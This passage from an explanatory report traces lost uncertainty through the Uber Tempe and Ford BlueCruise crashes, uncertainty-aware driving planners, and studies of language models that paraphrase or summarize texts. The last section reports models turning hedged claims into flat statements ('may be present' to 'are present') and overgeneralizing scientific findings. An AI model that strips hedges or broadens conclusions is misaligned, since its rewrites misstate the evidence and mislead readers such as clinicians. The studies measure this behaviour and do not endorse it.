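At that speed, the car covers six metres in 0.3 seconds. In a one-second delay it would travel 20 m, so suppression would have used more than three times the available margin. Under Uber's rule as written, suppression would not have started at 2.6 seconds, because braking within the limits was still sufficient. But a decision to brake half a second later would have counted as an emergency and triggered the delay. If the obstacle then stayed in the way, the car would be even less able to stop within its limits after the delay. It could then brake hard only if the hazard had changed during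 the delay, for instance because the person had walked on.

The next table shows what braking at different moments would have achieved. In the last row, the deceleration is the 0.92 g that police measured for this car on this road, and the brakes are assumed to take 0.3 seconds to reach full force.

| Braking starts | Limits on braking | Distance needed to stop | Distance left | Speed at impact |
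|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 s before impact | 7 m/s², 5 m/s³ | 42 m | 48 m | no impact |
| 1.6 s, after a one-second delay | 7 m/s², 5 m/s³ | 42 m | 28 m | about 30 mph |
| 1.2 s | 7 m/s², 5 m/s³ | 40 m | 22 m | about 35 mph |
| 1.2 s | 7 m/s², 20 m/s³ | 30 m | 22 m | about 23 mph |
| 1.2 s | full braking | 24 m | 22 m | about 11 mph |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. If Uber had removed only the one-second delay, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the jerk limit would have kept it from braking hard in the remaining time. The failure to recognise her path earlier mattered much more than the delay.

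These figures are for a full stop, which was not strictly necessary, since a car that slows down may pass behind a pedestrian. That happened in most of the simulations that Volvo ran for the investigation. The XC90 came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with these systems on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, and the braking started 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

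The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped it in time by braking as hard as possible within the next 1.9 seconds. Braking at 0.92 g, the car would stop from 44 mph in just over two seconds and about 21 m. At a constant 44 mph it would cover that distance in 1.1 seconds, so the NTSB's estimate looks cautious, and the driver may have had nearly a second longer to start braking.

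Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The newer version classified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 m, 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This test cannot show how much the changes to the prediction rules helped, because the newer version also classified her correctly. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, says the software had changes beyond those to prediction and braking.

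### How well the crash fits the pattern

The log shows labels but no probabilities, and nothing in the NTSB's account indicates that the perception software sent the planner a confidence estimate, calibrated or otherwise. Tempe is therefore not a clear case of a downstream module ignoring a reliable uncertainty estimate. However, the downstream software did receive a sequence of labels that kept contradicting one another, and it could have treated the contradictions as a warning.

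It is hard to say whether such a warning would have been useful in general. Labels may change repeatedly for many harmless objects, such as bushes or parked trailers, and a car that slowed for all of them might be undrivable. Uber's fleet had covered this route about 50,000 times, so the company had the data to find out how often labels changed when there was no danger, but the NTSB doesn't report such a count.

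Passing on a probability for each label would not have been enough either. Suppose the perception software had reported a 40% chance of a vehicle, 30% of a bicycle and 30% of an unknown object. The system normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay still. A planner that weighed all three would still have had no prediction in which the object crossed the road. The system never labelled the victim a pedestrian, and even that label would not have given her the goal of crossing, because the designers had not provided for jaywalking. The system could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only from a pedestrian's observed movement, and only while the label stayed the same. As in Doyle's example of the unstable controller, the probabilities would not have accounted for what the model left out.

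A planner could still have used the uncertainty about the object by relying less on its label and more on its movement, or by slowing down until the object became clearer. Planners that account for perception uncertainty are designed to do this in a principled way. In Tempe, just keeping the object's earlier positions might have been enough.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Her account was streaming a television show for the entire drive, and she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The crash thus involved a second failed hand-off, from the software to a person, and a better planner would have mattered less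 if she had been watching.

The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, probably while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

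### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber first shortened the action-suppression delay and then removed it. It also let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash it couldn't prevent, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³.

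After the crash, Uber began leaving Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking on while its own system was driving. The two companies had previously considered the systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which command took priority. It also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

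Uber reported no increase in false alarms or needless hard braking after it removed the delay. This is encouraging, but the cars were driving at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car can stop in about 11 m under the new limits, compared with about 32 m at 45 mph, so it can wait longer before braking for an object it is unsure about. The result is therefore only weak evidence about whether the original worry was justified on faster roads.

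### A detection with zero confidence

A later crash involved a system that did attach a confidence score to its detections. In the early hours of 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling through roadworks in Philadelphia at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The car was using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, which requires the driver to keep watching the road. The Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra and pushed it into a Toyota Prius, killing the drivers of both.

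According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the system first detected the stationary Elantra in its combined radar and camera data 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking required a 5, so the car did not brake. The NTSB thinks only the radar had detected the Elantra. Radar can falsely identify bridges and other fixed structures as obstacles, so manufacturers may hold back emergency braking when only radar detects an obstacle.

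The software discounted an uncertain detection that was correct, but acting on it would have changed little because the Elantra was about 15 m away. Even if the Ford had instantly braked at 1 g, it would still have hit the Elantra at about 60 mph. The larger fault was that the sensors detected the car so late. The driver was probably using her phone, and the NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol was well above the legal limit.

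Ford had also set a fixed rule that above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control would not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors had never detected moving. Ford's reason was again false alarms, which become more likely at the long distances that matter at high speed. *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, gives the threshold as 62 mph. The rule probably made no difference in Philadelphia, where the log contains no stationary vehicle until the last 0.4 seconds. It would matter if the sensors detected a stopped car early enough to brake, because the cruise control would ignore the car however clear the detection was.

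In April 2026 the NTSB (2026) recommended that Ford keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is driving. It was already on in the Philadelphia crash. A new federal standard goes further by requiring most new cars, from September 2029, to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds of up to 62 mph. According to the NTSB, a car braking at 1 g from that speed has to start at least 146 feet (about 45 m) before the obstacle. If the sensors first register the obstacle at 15 m, lowering the confidence needed for braking would not let the car stop in time.

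## Planners for automated vehicles that use perception uncertainty

Ford's emergency braking acted on a detection only if its confidence reached a fixed level. Researchers have built planners that respond more gradually, keeping further away from objects whose position or movement is harder to predict. In simulation, these planners often do better than ones that ignore uncertainty, though it is less clear that using uncertainty is the reason.

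### What perception passes on

Automated cars commonly run four modules in sequence. Perception finds the objects around the car and estimates the position, speed and class of each. Prediction estimates where they will be over the next few seconds, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Perception usually also computes how uncertain its estimates are. A classifier gives every class a probability, and many trackers, which link detections of the same object over time, produce a covariance for its position. But *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the typical interface passes on only the most likely values. Prediction networks often output a distribution over future positions, but the distribution the planner receives may then leave out the uncertainty about each object's current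 state.

McAllister, Gal and colleagues (2017) gave an early statement of the problem in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. They argued that every module should accept the uncertainty of the module before it and pass on its own. In their hypothetical example, an automated car approaches a junction, and its perception module fails to detect that an oncoming car is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing. If the perception module passes on only its best guess, the prediction module predicts that the other car will go straight on. If it also passes on its uncertainty about the lane and the indicator, the prediction module can allow for a turn across the automated car's path, and the planner can react in time. The researchers knew of no existing work on how prediction should handle uncertain inputs.

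In *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021), Ivanovic, Lee, McAllister and colleagues found that 2.1% of tracked objects in data from Lyft's test cars changed their most likely class during observation. At that rate, a scene with 50 objects would contain about one whose label changes, so a car that slowed down for every change would slow down often. Smoothing the labels with a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1–3% of these cases.

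Passing on Lyft's class probabilities would have added almost no information, because the classifier nearly always put close to 100% on one class, even though some of those labels later changed. The group therefore released a new dataset, PUP, with raw class probabilities from test cars in Tokyo. These probabilities seem underconfident. Their spread for cars implies an average confidence of at most about 76%, while the classifier was right 96.8% of the time on a labelled sample from the same region. A prediction network can still use such scores, because it can learn from its training data which scores go with which movements.

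Trajectron++, a prediction network from 2020, treats the positions it receives as exact. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* tested it on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, using positions from a real detector and tracker. The regions it predicted for where vehicles would be three seconds later should have contained their true positions 86% of the time, but did so only about 15% of the time.

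Adding the tracker's covariance to the inputs was not enough to fix this. The researchers blame the training, which favours narrow distributions because it rewards the network for concentrating probability on the recorded position. That reward should not by itself cause overconfidence on new data, because it also penalises narrow distributions in the wrong place, but a network that overfits its training data can become overconfident. When the researchers added a penalty for distributions that differ from the tracker's own, the share rose from 15% to 55%, and the average error of the predicted position fell from 3.7 m to 3.1 m. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (2026) also passes on the tracker's uncertainty about which detection belongs to which pedestrian.

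### From a covariance to a safety margin

A planner can use a chance constraint to turn a covariance into a distance to keep. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with simple geometry. For each future moment, the prediction module gives the planner a mean and covariance for the position of the other car's centre. If the error is bell-shaped, equally likely positions lie on ellipses around the mean. For a chosen probability p, the planner uses the ellipse that contains the other car's centre with that probability. For p = 95%, the ellipse extends 2.45 standard deviations from the mean, the same factor that relates the 95% radius of a phone's location estimate to its standard deviation.

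The planner then enlarges the ellipse by half the cars' combined length along the road and half their combined width across it, because two cars that face along the road overlap if their centres are closer than this in both directions. It keeps the centre of its own car outside the enlarged region, so the cars cannot touch as long as the other car's centre is in the original ellipse. The probability of no collision is therefore at least p. For a quick check, the program rescales the map so that the ellipse becomes a circle and measures one distance.

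The ellipse adds the following margins to the space the cars take up. The last column gives the margin that a 5% limit on collision risk would actually require.

| Standard deviation of the other car's position | Margin from the 95% ellipse | Margin that keeps the risk below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 m | 0.35 m | 0.23 m |
| 0.5 m | 1.2 m | 0.8 m |
| 1 m | 2.4 m | 1.6 m |
| 2 m | 4.9 m | 3.3 m |

Suppose two cars, each 1.9 m wide, drive in the middle of neighbouring lanes that are 3.5 m wide, leaving 1.6 m between them. If the perception uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, one car may overtake the other. If the standard deviation is 2 m, it needs a gap of 4.9 m to overtake, so it has to stay behind.

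The last column shows that a smaller region would still guarantee the chosen probability, although Shah and colleagues call theirs the smallest that does. A car just outside the region collides only if the other car is beyond its ellipse on that side. For a bell-shaped error, the probability of this is at most 0.7%, far below the 5% that p seems to allow. A 5% limit requires a margin of only 1.64 standard deviations. However, the constraint applies separately to each car and each future moment, so the risks add up over a whole manoeuvre.

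Trajectron++ predicts several possible futures for each car, such as going straight on or turning right. The planner must keep the margins in every future it considers, so an unlikely turn blocks as much road as a likely one. Only the first step of the plan has to be the same for all futures, and after that the plan can branch according to what the other car does. Within these limits, the planner looks for a smooth path that stays close to its route.

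The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the covariance. In the nuScenes test, the three-standard-deviation region, which should contain 99% of true positions, contained about 21%. If a planner had used the smaller "95%" ellipse from that predictor, the ellipse would have contained the other car at most about a fifth of the time.

Covariances can also be too wide to be useful. McAllister and colleagues warned that for predictions three to ten seconds ahead, every part of the road may have some chance of being occupied, unless the prediction accounts for how other drivers will respond to the car. They also noted that a car that minimised only collision risk would never move.

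### Estimated uncertainty or a fixed margin

In *Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles by Quantifying Uncertainties*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared three planners for a simulated car. A chance-constrained planner used the uncertainty estimates of its own object detector, a simpler planner kept the same extra distance from every vehicle, and a third treated every detection as exact. The car had to change lanes in dense traffic or turn left at a junction without signals, in six situations with 100 trials each.

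Averaged over the six situations, the planner that ignored uncertainty found a collision-free path in 87% of trials, compared with 96% for the planner with estimated uncertainty and 99% for the one with a fixed allowance. Ignoring uncertainty was clearly the most dangerous option, but estimating it for each object was no safer than using a generous fixed allowance.

The estimates did give the planner more room to drive. In the hardest lane change, the planner that used them found a safe way to the goal in 53% of attempts, compared with 24% for the one that used a fixed allowance, and its paths were 39 m long instead of 47 m. The differences were much smaller in the other five situations. All of these differences also depend on the size of the fixed allowance, since a slightly smaller one might have left more room without many more collisions. Li and colleagues could not check directly whether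 the detector's estimates were right, because the available datasets contain no true values for uncertainty.

### Two predictors in a closed loop

Shah and colleagues ran the most direct test of passing uncertainty all the way to the planner. They connected the same chance-constrained planner to two predictors, Trajectron++ and its successor HAICU. HAICU uses each object's position, speed and probability of belonging to every class, while Trajectron++ uses a single class label.

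They trained both predictors on PUP and tested them on nuPlan, a benchmark that turns recorded traffic into simulations. The test was closed-loop, so the simulated car's decisions determined its position at the next step. The other vehicles reacted to it. The planning horizon was either three or eight seconds.

The baseline predictor assumes that every vehicle will keep its current speed and direction. It reports a standard deviation of 0.14 m for every future position, whether a fraction of a second or eight seconds ahead. The table shows progress relative to that of an expert driver, with standard errors after the ± sign.

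| | HAICU | Trajectron++ | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, 3 s ahead | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.04 |
| Overall score, 8 s ahead | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
| Progress, 3 s ahead | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 0.85 ± 0.09 | 0.78 ± 0.08 |
| Progress, 8 s ahead | 0.68 ± 0.08 | 0.43 ± 0.11 | 0.77 ± 0.07 |
| Time to collision, 3 s ahead | 1.4 ± 0.6 s | 0.9 ± 0.6 s | 0.7 ± 0.4 s |
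| Time to collision, 8 s ahead | 2.5 ± 0.7 s | 1.2 ± 0.4 s | 1.7 ± 0.8 s |

If the runs were independent, HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ in the overall score at eight seconds is more than three times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At three seconds, the lead is only slightly larger than the standard error. HAICU's lead over the baseline at eight seconds is also only slightly larger than the standard error, and at three seconds their scores are nearly the same.

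The baseline's result casts doubt on the view that good uncertainty estimates made the difference. The baseline outscored Trajectron++ at both horizons, even though its uncertainty estimates are far too narrow at long range. They give each vehicle a 95% probability of being within about 35 cm of where its present speed would take it in eight seconds.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the quality of the predicted distribution matters more for planning than the accuracy of the best guess. They measure that quality mainly with the negative log-likelihood, which is high when a predictor assigned low probability to what happened. At eight seconds it was 2.0 for HAICU, 3.3 for Trajectron++ and 1,720 for the baseline, yet the baseline came second in the driving score. Accuracy does not explain the ranking either. The baseline's predicted positions were the most accurate and HAICU's were the least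 accurate, with an average error of 5.7 m even for the best of five predicted paths. With only three predictors, the test can't show which property matters more.

### Where HAICU's lead came from

The class probabilities can't have helped HAICU during the driving test, because nuPlan doesn't contain any. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and propose training a perception system to provide them. Training on uncertain labels may still have made HAICU more robust, but the test doesn't isolate that effect.

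They also describe the class probabilities as the only difference between the two predictors, but the original HAICU paper lists several others. Trajectron++ has separate network weights for each class and restricts vehicles to movements that a car can make, while HAICU uses one set of weights for all classes and lets every object move in any direction. In that paper, Ivanovic and colleagues also tested a version of HAICU that received only the most likely class. On PUP, the average error after three seconds was 1.52 m for Trajectron++, 1.41 m for this label-only version and 1.35 m for the full one. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the other design changes, and one third from the class probabilities. On the Lyft data, where the probabilities carried almost no information, the label-only version was as good as the full one, and both beat Trajectron++. Running the label-only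 version in nuPlan would show how much of HAICU's lead there also comes from the other design changes.

Better calibration is another doubtful explanation. On nuPlan, HAICU and Trajectron++ had the same calibration error at eight seconds (0.13). At three seconds, HAICU's error was slightly higher than Trajectron++'s (0.19 against 0.17), and the baseline's was the lowest (0.08). Shah and colleagues call HAICU better calibrated because its negative log-likelihood and entropy were lower. But low entropy only means that a distribution is narrow, and a narrow distribution can be badly calibrated.

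The entropies suggest why Trajectron++ did so badly at the longer horizon. If the error is the same in all directions, they correspond to a typical standard deviation at eight seconds of about 2.4 m for Trajectron++ and 0.95 m for HAICU. With a 95% ellipse, the margins would be 5.9 m and 2.3 m. A car that must stay almost six metres from the predicted positions of others has little room to move, which fits Trajectron++'s low progress of 0.43. At three seconds, both standard deviations were about 0.2 m and the scores were close.

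A further experiment can test this explanation. The researchers multiplied all the predicted covariances by a constant before the planner used them. A constant of one quarter halves the width of every ellipse.

| Width of the ellipses | HAICU, overall score | Trajectron++, overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 times the original | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
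| 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 1.73 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 2.00 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 2.24 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Halving the width of its ellipses raised Trajectron++'s score by only 0.02. If it was planning eight seconds ahead in this experiment, as its low progress suggests, the narrower ellipses would have been close to HAICU's typical width, yet its score remained far below HAICU's. Excessive width therefore explains little of the gap. Shah and colleagues think Trajectron++ put its ellipses in the wrong places because it missed some possible futures, such as a car behind turning right, which only HAICU predicted. That is plausible, but it would be a failure of prediction, which a planner could not fix by using the reported covariance.

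The overall scores don't show the contrast the researchers describe between a predictable response to the scaling from HAICU and an erratic one from Trajectron++. Both models' scores tend to fall as the ellipses widen, and Trajectron++'s fall more smoothly, if anything. The standard errors are between 0.03 and 0.06, so most differences between neighbouring rows could be chance.

HAICU scored best with narrower ellipses, which the researchers take as a sign that its predictions are too cautious. The planner's region is also larger than necessary, which could explain the same result. Wider ellipses did not improve safety in this test. HAICU's average time to collision was longest with the original covariances, at 3.2 seconds, and fell to between 1.8 and 2.4 seconds with wider ones.

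Five of the seven researchers had made a similar comparison for a 2024 workshop. One predictor was measurably better, but the resulting plans differed only slightly. That test was open-loop, meaning the car returned to its recorded position after every step, so small differences could not build up. Together, the two results suggest that a better predictor may matter mainly because small differences accumulate, but they don't show that class uncertainty is what makes the predictor better.

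### The same uncertainty in different planners

The effect of an uncertainty estimate also depends on what the planner does with it. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* measured the uncertainty in Trajectron++'s output in two ways, by the spread of the most likely future and by how evenly the probability was divided among the possible futures. The planner kept further from the nearest vehicle when the chosen measure was high.

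The study compared each plan's driving cost with that of a system that knew the other vehicle's true future. When this planner used the spread as its measure of uncertainty, it drove better overall than one that ignored uncertainty. When it used the division among futures, its excess cost over the all-knowing system was twice that of the planner that ignored uncertainty, although it kept slightly further from other vehicles. A different planner, which stayed in the middle of its lane when uncertainty was high, drove well overall with either measure but came closer to other vehicles. The average changes in distance were only a few centimetres, if the study measures it in metres, and the test was open-loop, so the results show differences in tendency, not in crashes.

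The study derives how reliable a module's uncertainty has to be, given the module that will use it, but does not rank modules by how much their uncertainty matters. Suppose a tracker fails in 10% of cases where the detector's confidence scores are well calibrated and 60% of cases where they are not, and the whole system may fail in at most 20% of cases. Then the scores can be badly calibrated in at most a fifth of cases. If a better tracker fails in only 25% of the badly calibrated cases, that limit rises to two thirds.

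In a Boeing system that warns pilots about vehicles on the runway, a detector gives every object a confidence score, and a tracker uses the scores to decide whether the object is real. A simple tracker that took each score at face value missed 29% of objects, while one that ignored the scores missed 22%. A tracker that compared recent scores with past data missed 20% but raised more false alarms. The tracker that ignored the scores kept both misses and false alarms at acceptable levels over the widest range of image brightness.

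*Quantifying and Using System Uncertainty in UAV Navigation* (Arnez, Radermacher and Espinoza, 2022) tested a simulated drone on tracks of up to 32 gates, with five control networks each proposing a movement. On the harder tracks, the drone got through an average of 6 gates when it averaged the proposals, and 9 when the perception module also passed on its uncertainty. Averaging is risky when some networks propose going left and others right, because the average is straight ahead. When the drone instead followed the one network whose proposal depended least on the uncertain input, it got through 23 gates. This rule also chose the lowest proposed forward speed, so slower flight may account for part of the gain.

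### Uncertain maps and end-to-end systems

Some newer driving systems replace the separate modules with one large network, trained as a whole to turn camera images into a planned path. Many of these end-to-end systems map lanes and road edges as they drive. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) observe in *UncAD* that most of them treat this map as certain, although rain or a sharp bend can make it wrong. UncAD estimates how far off each point on the map may be and feeds these estimates to the parts of the network that predict and plan. It also generates several candidate paths and rejects those that risk crossing an uncertain road edge.

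On nuScenes, adding UncAD to an existing system, VAD, reduced the rate of planned collisions from 0.23% to 0.17% and the rate at which the planned path left the drivable area from 1.39% to 0.80%. With a stronger system, SparseDrive, the collision rate fell from 0.10% to 0.07% and the rate of leaving the drivable area from 1.06% to 0.88%. The relative improvements are large, but for collisions they amount to three to six cases in 10,000.

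| Version of VAD | Collisions | Leaves the drivable area |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.23% | 1.39% |
| Estimates map uncertainty | 0.25% | 1.01% |
| Also uses it in prediction and planning, with several candidate paths | 0.19% | 1.06% |
| Also rejects paths that may hit other vehicles | 0.18% | 1.06% |
| Also rejects paths near uncertain road edges | 0.17% | 0.80% |

Estimating the map's uncertainty did not reduce collisions by itself. Collisions fell when the planner began to use the uncertainty, but the same step also let it choose between several paths, which Yang and colleagues credit with part of the improvement. The clearest benefit of using the uncertainty is in the last row, where the planner left the drivable area about a quarter less often, though this step may also have added a plain check of the distance to the road edge.

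The rejection rule discards a path if the estimated probability density of a road edge along it is too high. But greater uncertainty about the edge's position spreads its probability more thinly. Taken literally, the rule would therefore stop rejecting paths once an edge became uncertain enough, which is when caution is most necessary. Whether this happens in practice depends on the threshold.

End-to-end systems pass long lists of numbers from one stage to the next. These may well contain information about uncertainty, but *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* points out that the effect of perceptual uncertainty is hard to examine in this form. An engineer using HAICU can change the probability that an object is a pedestrian and watch the prediction change, but an end-to-end network may not represent that probability as a separate number.

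Less is known about the cars now on the road. Shah and colleagues write that most automated vehicles operate without capturing the uncertainty in what they perceive, but they cite two research papers, from 2019 and 2022, rather than a survey of deployed systems. Neither those papers nor test results on public datasets can show what today's commercial systems do.

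## Language models that remove hedges when they rewrite or summarize

A language model that rewrites a text receives the writer's uncertainty in hedges such as "may" and "probably", whereas a driving planner often doesn't receive the uncertainty that the car's perception module computed. But the language model doesn't always keep the hedges, and people who read only the new version can't see what is missing.

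### One sentence through two rewrites

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly paraphrase sentences from chest X-ray reports. One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (a little fluid around the lungs). A paraphrase changed this to effusions that "may be present", and a later one changed it to effusions that "are present".

The first change is harmless, since "could" and "may" both express a possibility. The second presents that possibility as an observation. After reading the original, a doctor might compare an older image before deciding whether there is any fluid. The last version would lead the doctor to skip that step and look for the cause.

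Suppose that fluid is present in 30 of every 100 cases that radiologists describe this way. The original wording is then fair, and the final wording, without the hedge, is false in the other 70. If fluid were present in 98 of every 100 cases, the radiologists would be hedging too much and the rewrite would do little harm. Studies of rewriting generally measure how faithful the new text is to the old one, without checking whether the old one was calibrated.

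### How often the certainty changes

Belem and colleagues used 397 sentences that report scientific findings and 800 sentences from X-ray reports, half of which they selected for their uncertain wording. Five models paraphrased each sentence, rewrote the scientific findings as a New York Times journalist might, and simplified the X-ray sentences.

Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then rated on a five-point scale whether each rewrite or its source was more certain, without being told which was which. It rated each pair twice, with the order reversed, and the researchers counted the pair as unchanged if the two verdicts pointed in opposite directions. To check this method, they asked 129 people to judge 240 of the pairs. GPT-5.4 mini agreed with the average human judgement better than a typical participant did (a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34). The participants agreed only weakly with one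 another, so there is often no clear right answer.

The table shows the percentage of rewrites whose certainty differed from the source in either direction.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
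| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The judge probably reported some of these changes in error. In an earlier test, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 mini 100 pairs written to be equally certain, and it found a difference in 13 of them. That 13% is about the same as the rate in the table for GPT-5.4 nano's simplified X-ray sentences. Many of the other changes are slight. When the researchers counted only clear differences in the news task, the rates fell from 44–75% to 4–16%.

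Most of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often on the scientific sentences, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it on the X-ray sentences. The imbalance was larger for whole documents. When the models paraphrased or summarized 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15–25% of the matched claims, and they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues treat this result as preliminary because they haven't validated their claim-matching method against human judgements.

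Larger models did not all behave the same way. The study reports how often certainty changed and how often it rose, and the difference between the two is how often it fell.

| Model | News: raised | News: lowered | X-ray paraphrase: raised | X-ray paraphrase: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
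| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

In the news task, GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it, which doesn't fit the general bias towards confidence that Belem and colleagues describe. GPT-5.4 mini also lowered certainty more often than it raised it. An older classifier from outside the GPT family showed the same pattern, so the result probably wasn't just due to the judge's bias towards GPT models.

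The change also depends on how certain a sentence was to begin with. Four of the five original models made 50–75% of the most tentative scientific sentences more certain and 20–50% of the most confident ones less certain, so part of the effect is a shift towards moderate certainty.

### Passing a text from model to model

When each model paraphrased its own output five times, the certainty of the scientific sentences changed mostly in the first round, while the certainty of the X-ray sentences kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain than the originals after one round and 40% after five, while the share it made less certain stayed about the same.

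Belem and colleagues suggest that the X-ray sentences contained more hedges that could be removed, 4.84 per 100 words compared with 1.54 in the scientific sentences. Their selection of uncertain sentences accounts for some of that difference.

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) used much longer chains, with 100 steps in each chain and 100 chains for every text. Gemini 3.0 Flash received a text and an instruction to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent, a fresh copy of the same model with the same instruction. The instruction permits omissions, so these experiments show which parts of a message the model keeps when it is asked to relay what is important. An orchestrator performs a similar task when it relays a subagent's reply.

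The first text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. It contained 26 tracked details, of which an average of 8.8 (34%) survived. Most losses came in the first 20 steps, and the text shrank to about 50 words. The name of the city survived in every chain, and the vote count survived in 30%. Hedges were among the first details to disappear, with a half-life of one step. At the end, the researchers asked the model to write for a human reader, but the number of details barely changed because the missing ones were no longer in the model's input.

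The evidence about hedges is thin because the article contained only two, and one was the phrase "acknowledged concerns". The other was a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase". Ghafouri and Ferrara infer that such statements may lose their qualification and be presented as facts. But claims disappeared as quickly as hedges did, and the study doesn't report how often a claim remained after its hedge was removed. If the whole warning disappears, readers are left unaware that costs may rise, rather than overconfident that they will.

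In the second study, which measured certainty directly, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten texts of 55–60 words about artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same facts but very different levels of confidence. The link was described as "speculative" in the most tentative text and as a "mathematical fact" in the most extreme. On a scale from 0 (highly hedged) to 10 (absolute certainty), the texts initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, all ten scored close to 4.4.

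The chains therefore toned down the overconfident texts too. The four most hedged texts gained between 0.5 and 1.8 points, and the five most assertive lost between 1.3 and 2.6. Ghafouri and Ferrara take the larger losses as a sign that the model penalizes overclaiming more than hedging. A simpler explanation is that the assertive texts started further from 4.4, so they had further to move.

The change may have improved most of these texts, because all ten described the same facts and couldn't all have expressed the right degree of confidence. But the final wording, like the mechanic's "battery, 60%" for every customer, doesn't help readers tell a strong claim from a weak one.

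The study covered only one topic, so it can't show whether 4.4 is a general default or reflects the model's own assessment of the evidence on sweeteners. A text about a settled fact, such as the boiling point of water, might have ended up much higher.

The results from the two sets of chains seem to conflict, since certainty in the X-ray sentences mostly increased. They would be consistent if the models tend towards plain statements. X-ray reports contain many hedges but little emphatic wording, so a model that removes both would mostly make the reports more certain.

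### Losing the scope of a finding

Scientific texts also limit their claims by saying whom the researchers studied, for how long and at what dose. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examines whether 10 models kept these limits in 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts from leading journals and 100 full medical articles.

The researchers classed a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a quantifier ("statins reduce cardiovascular events"), used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action. For each model, they subtracted the number of source texts with broad conclusions from the number of summaries with them. For example, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, but 89 of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries did, so the excess was 69%. For the three worst models, the excess ranged from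 26% to 73%, depending on the model and the prompt.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 67% |
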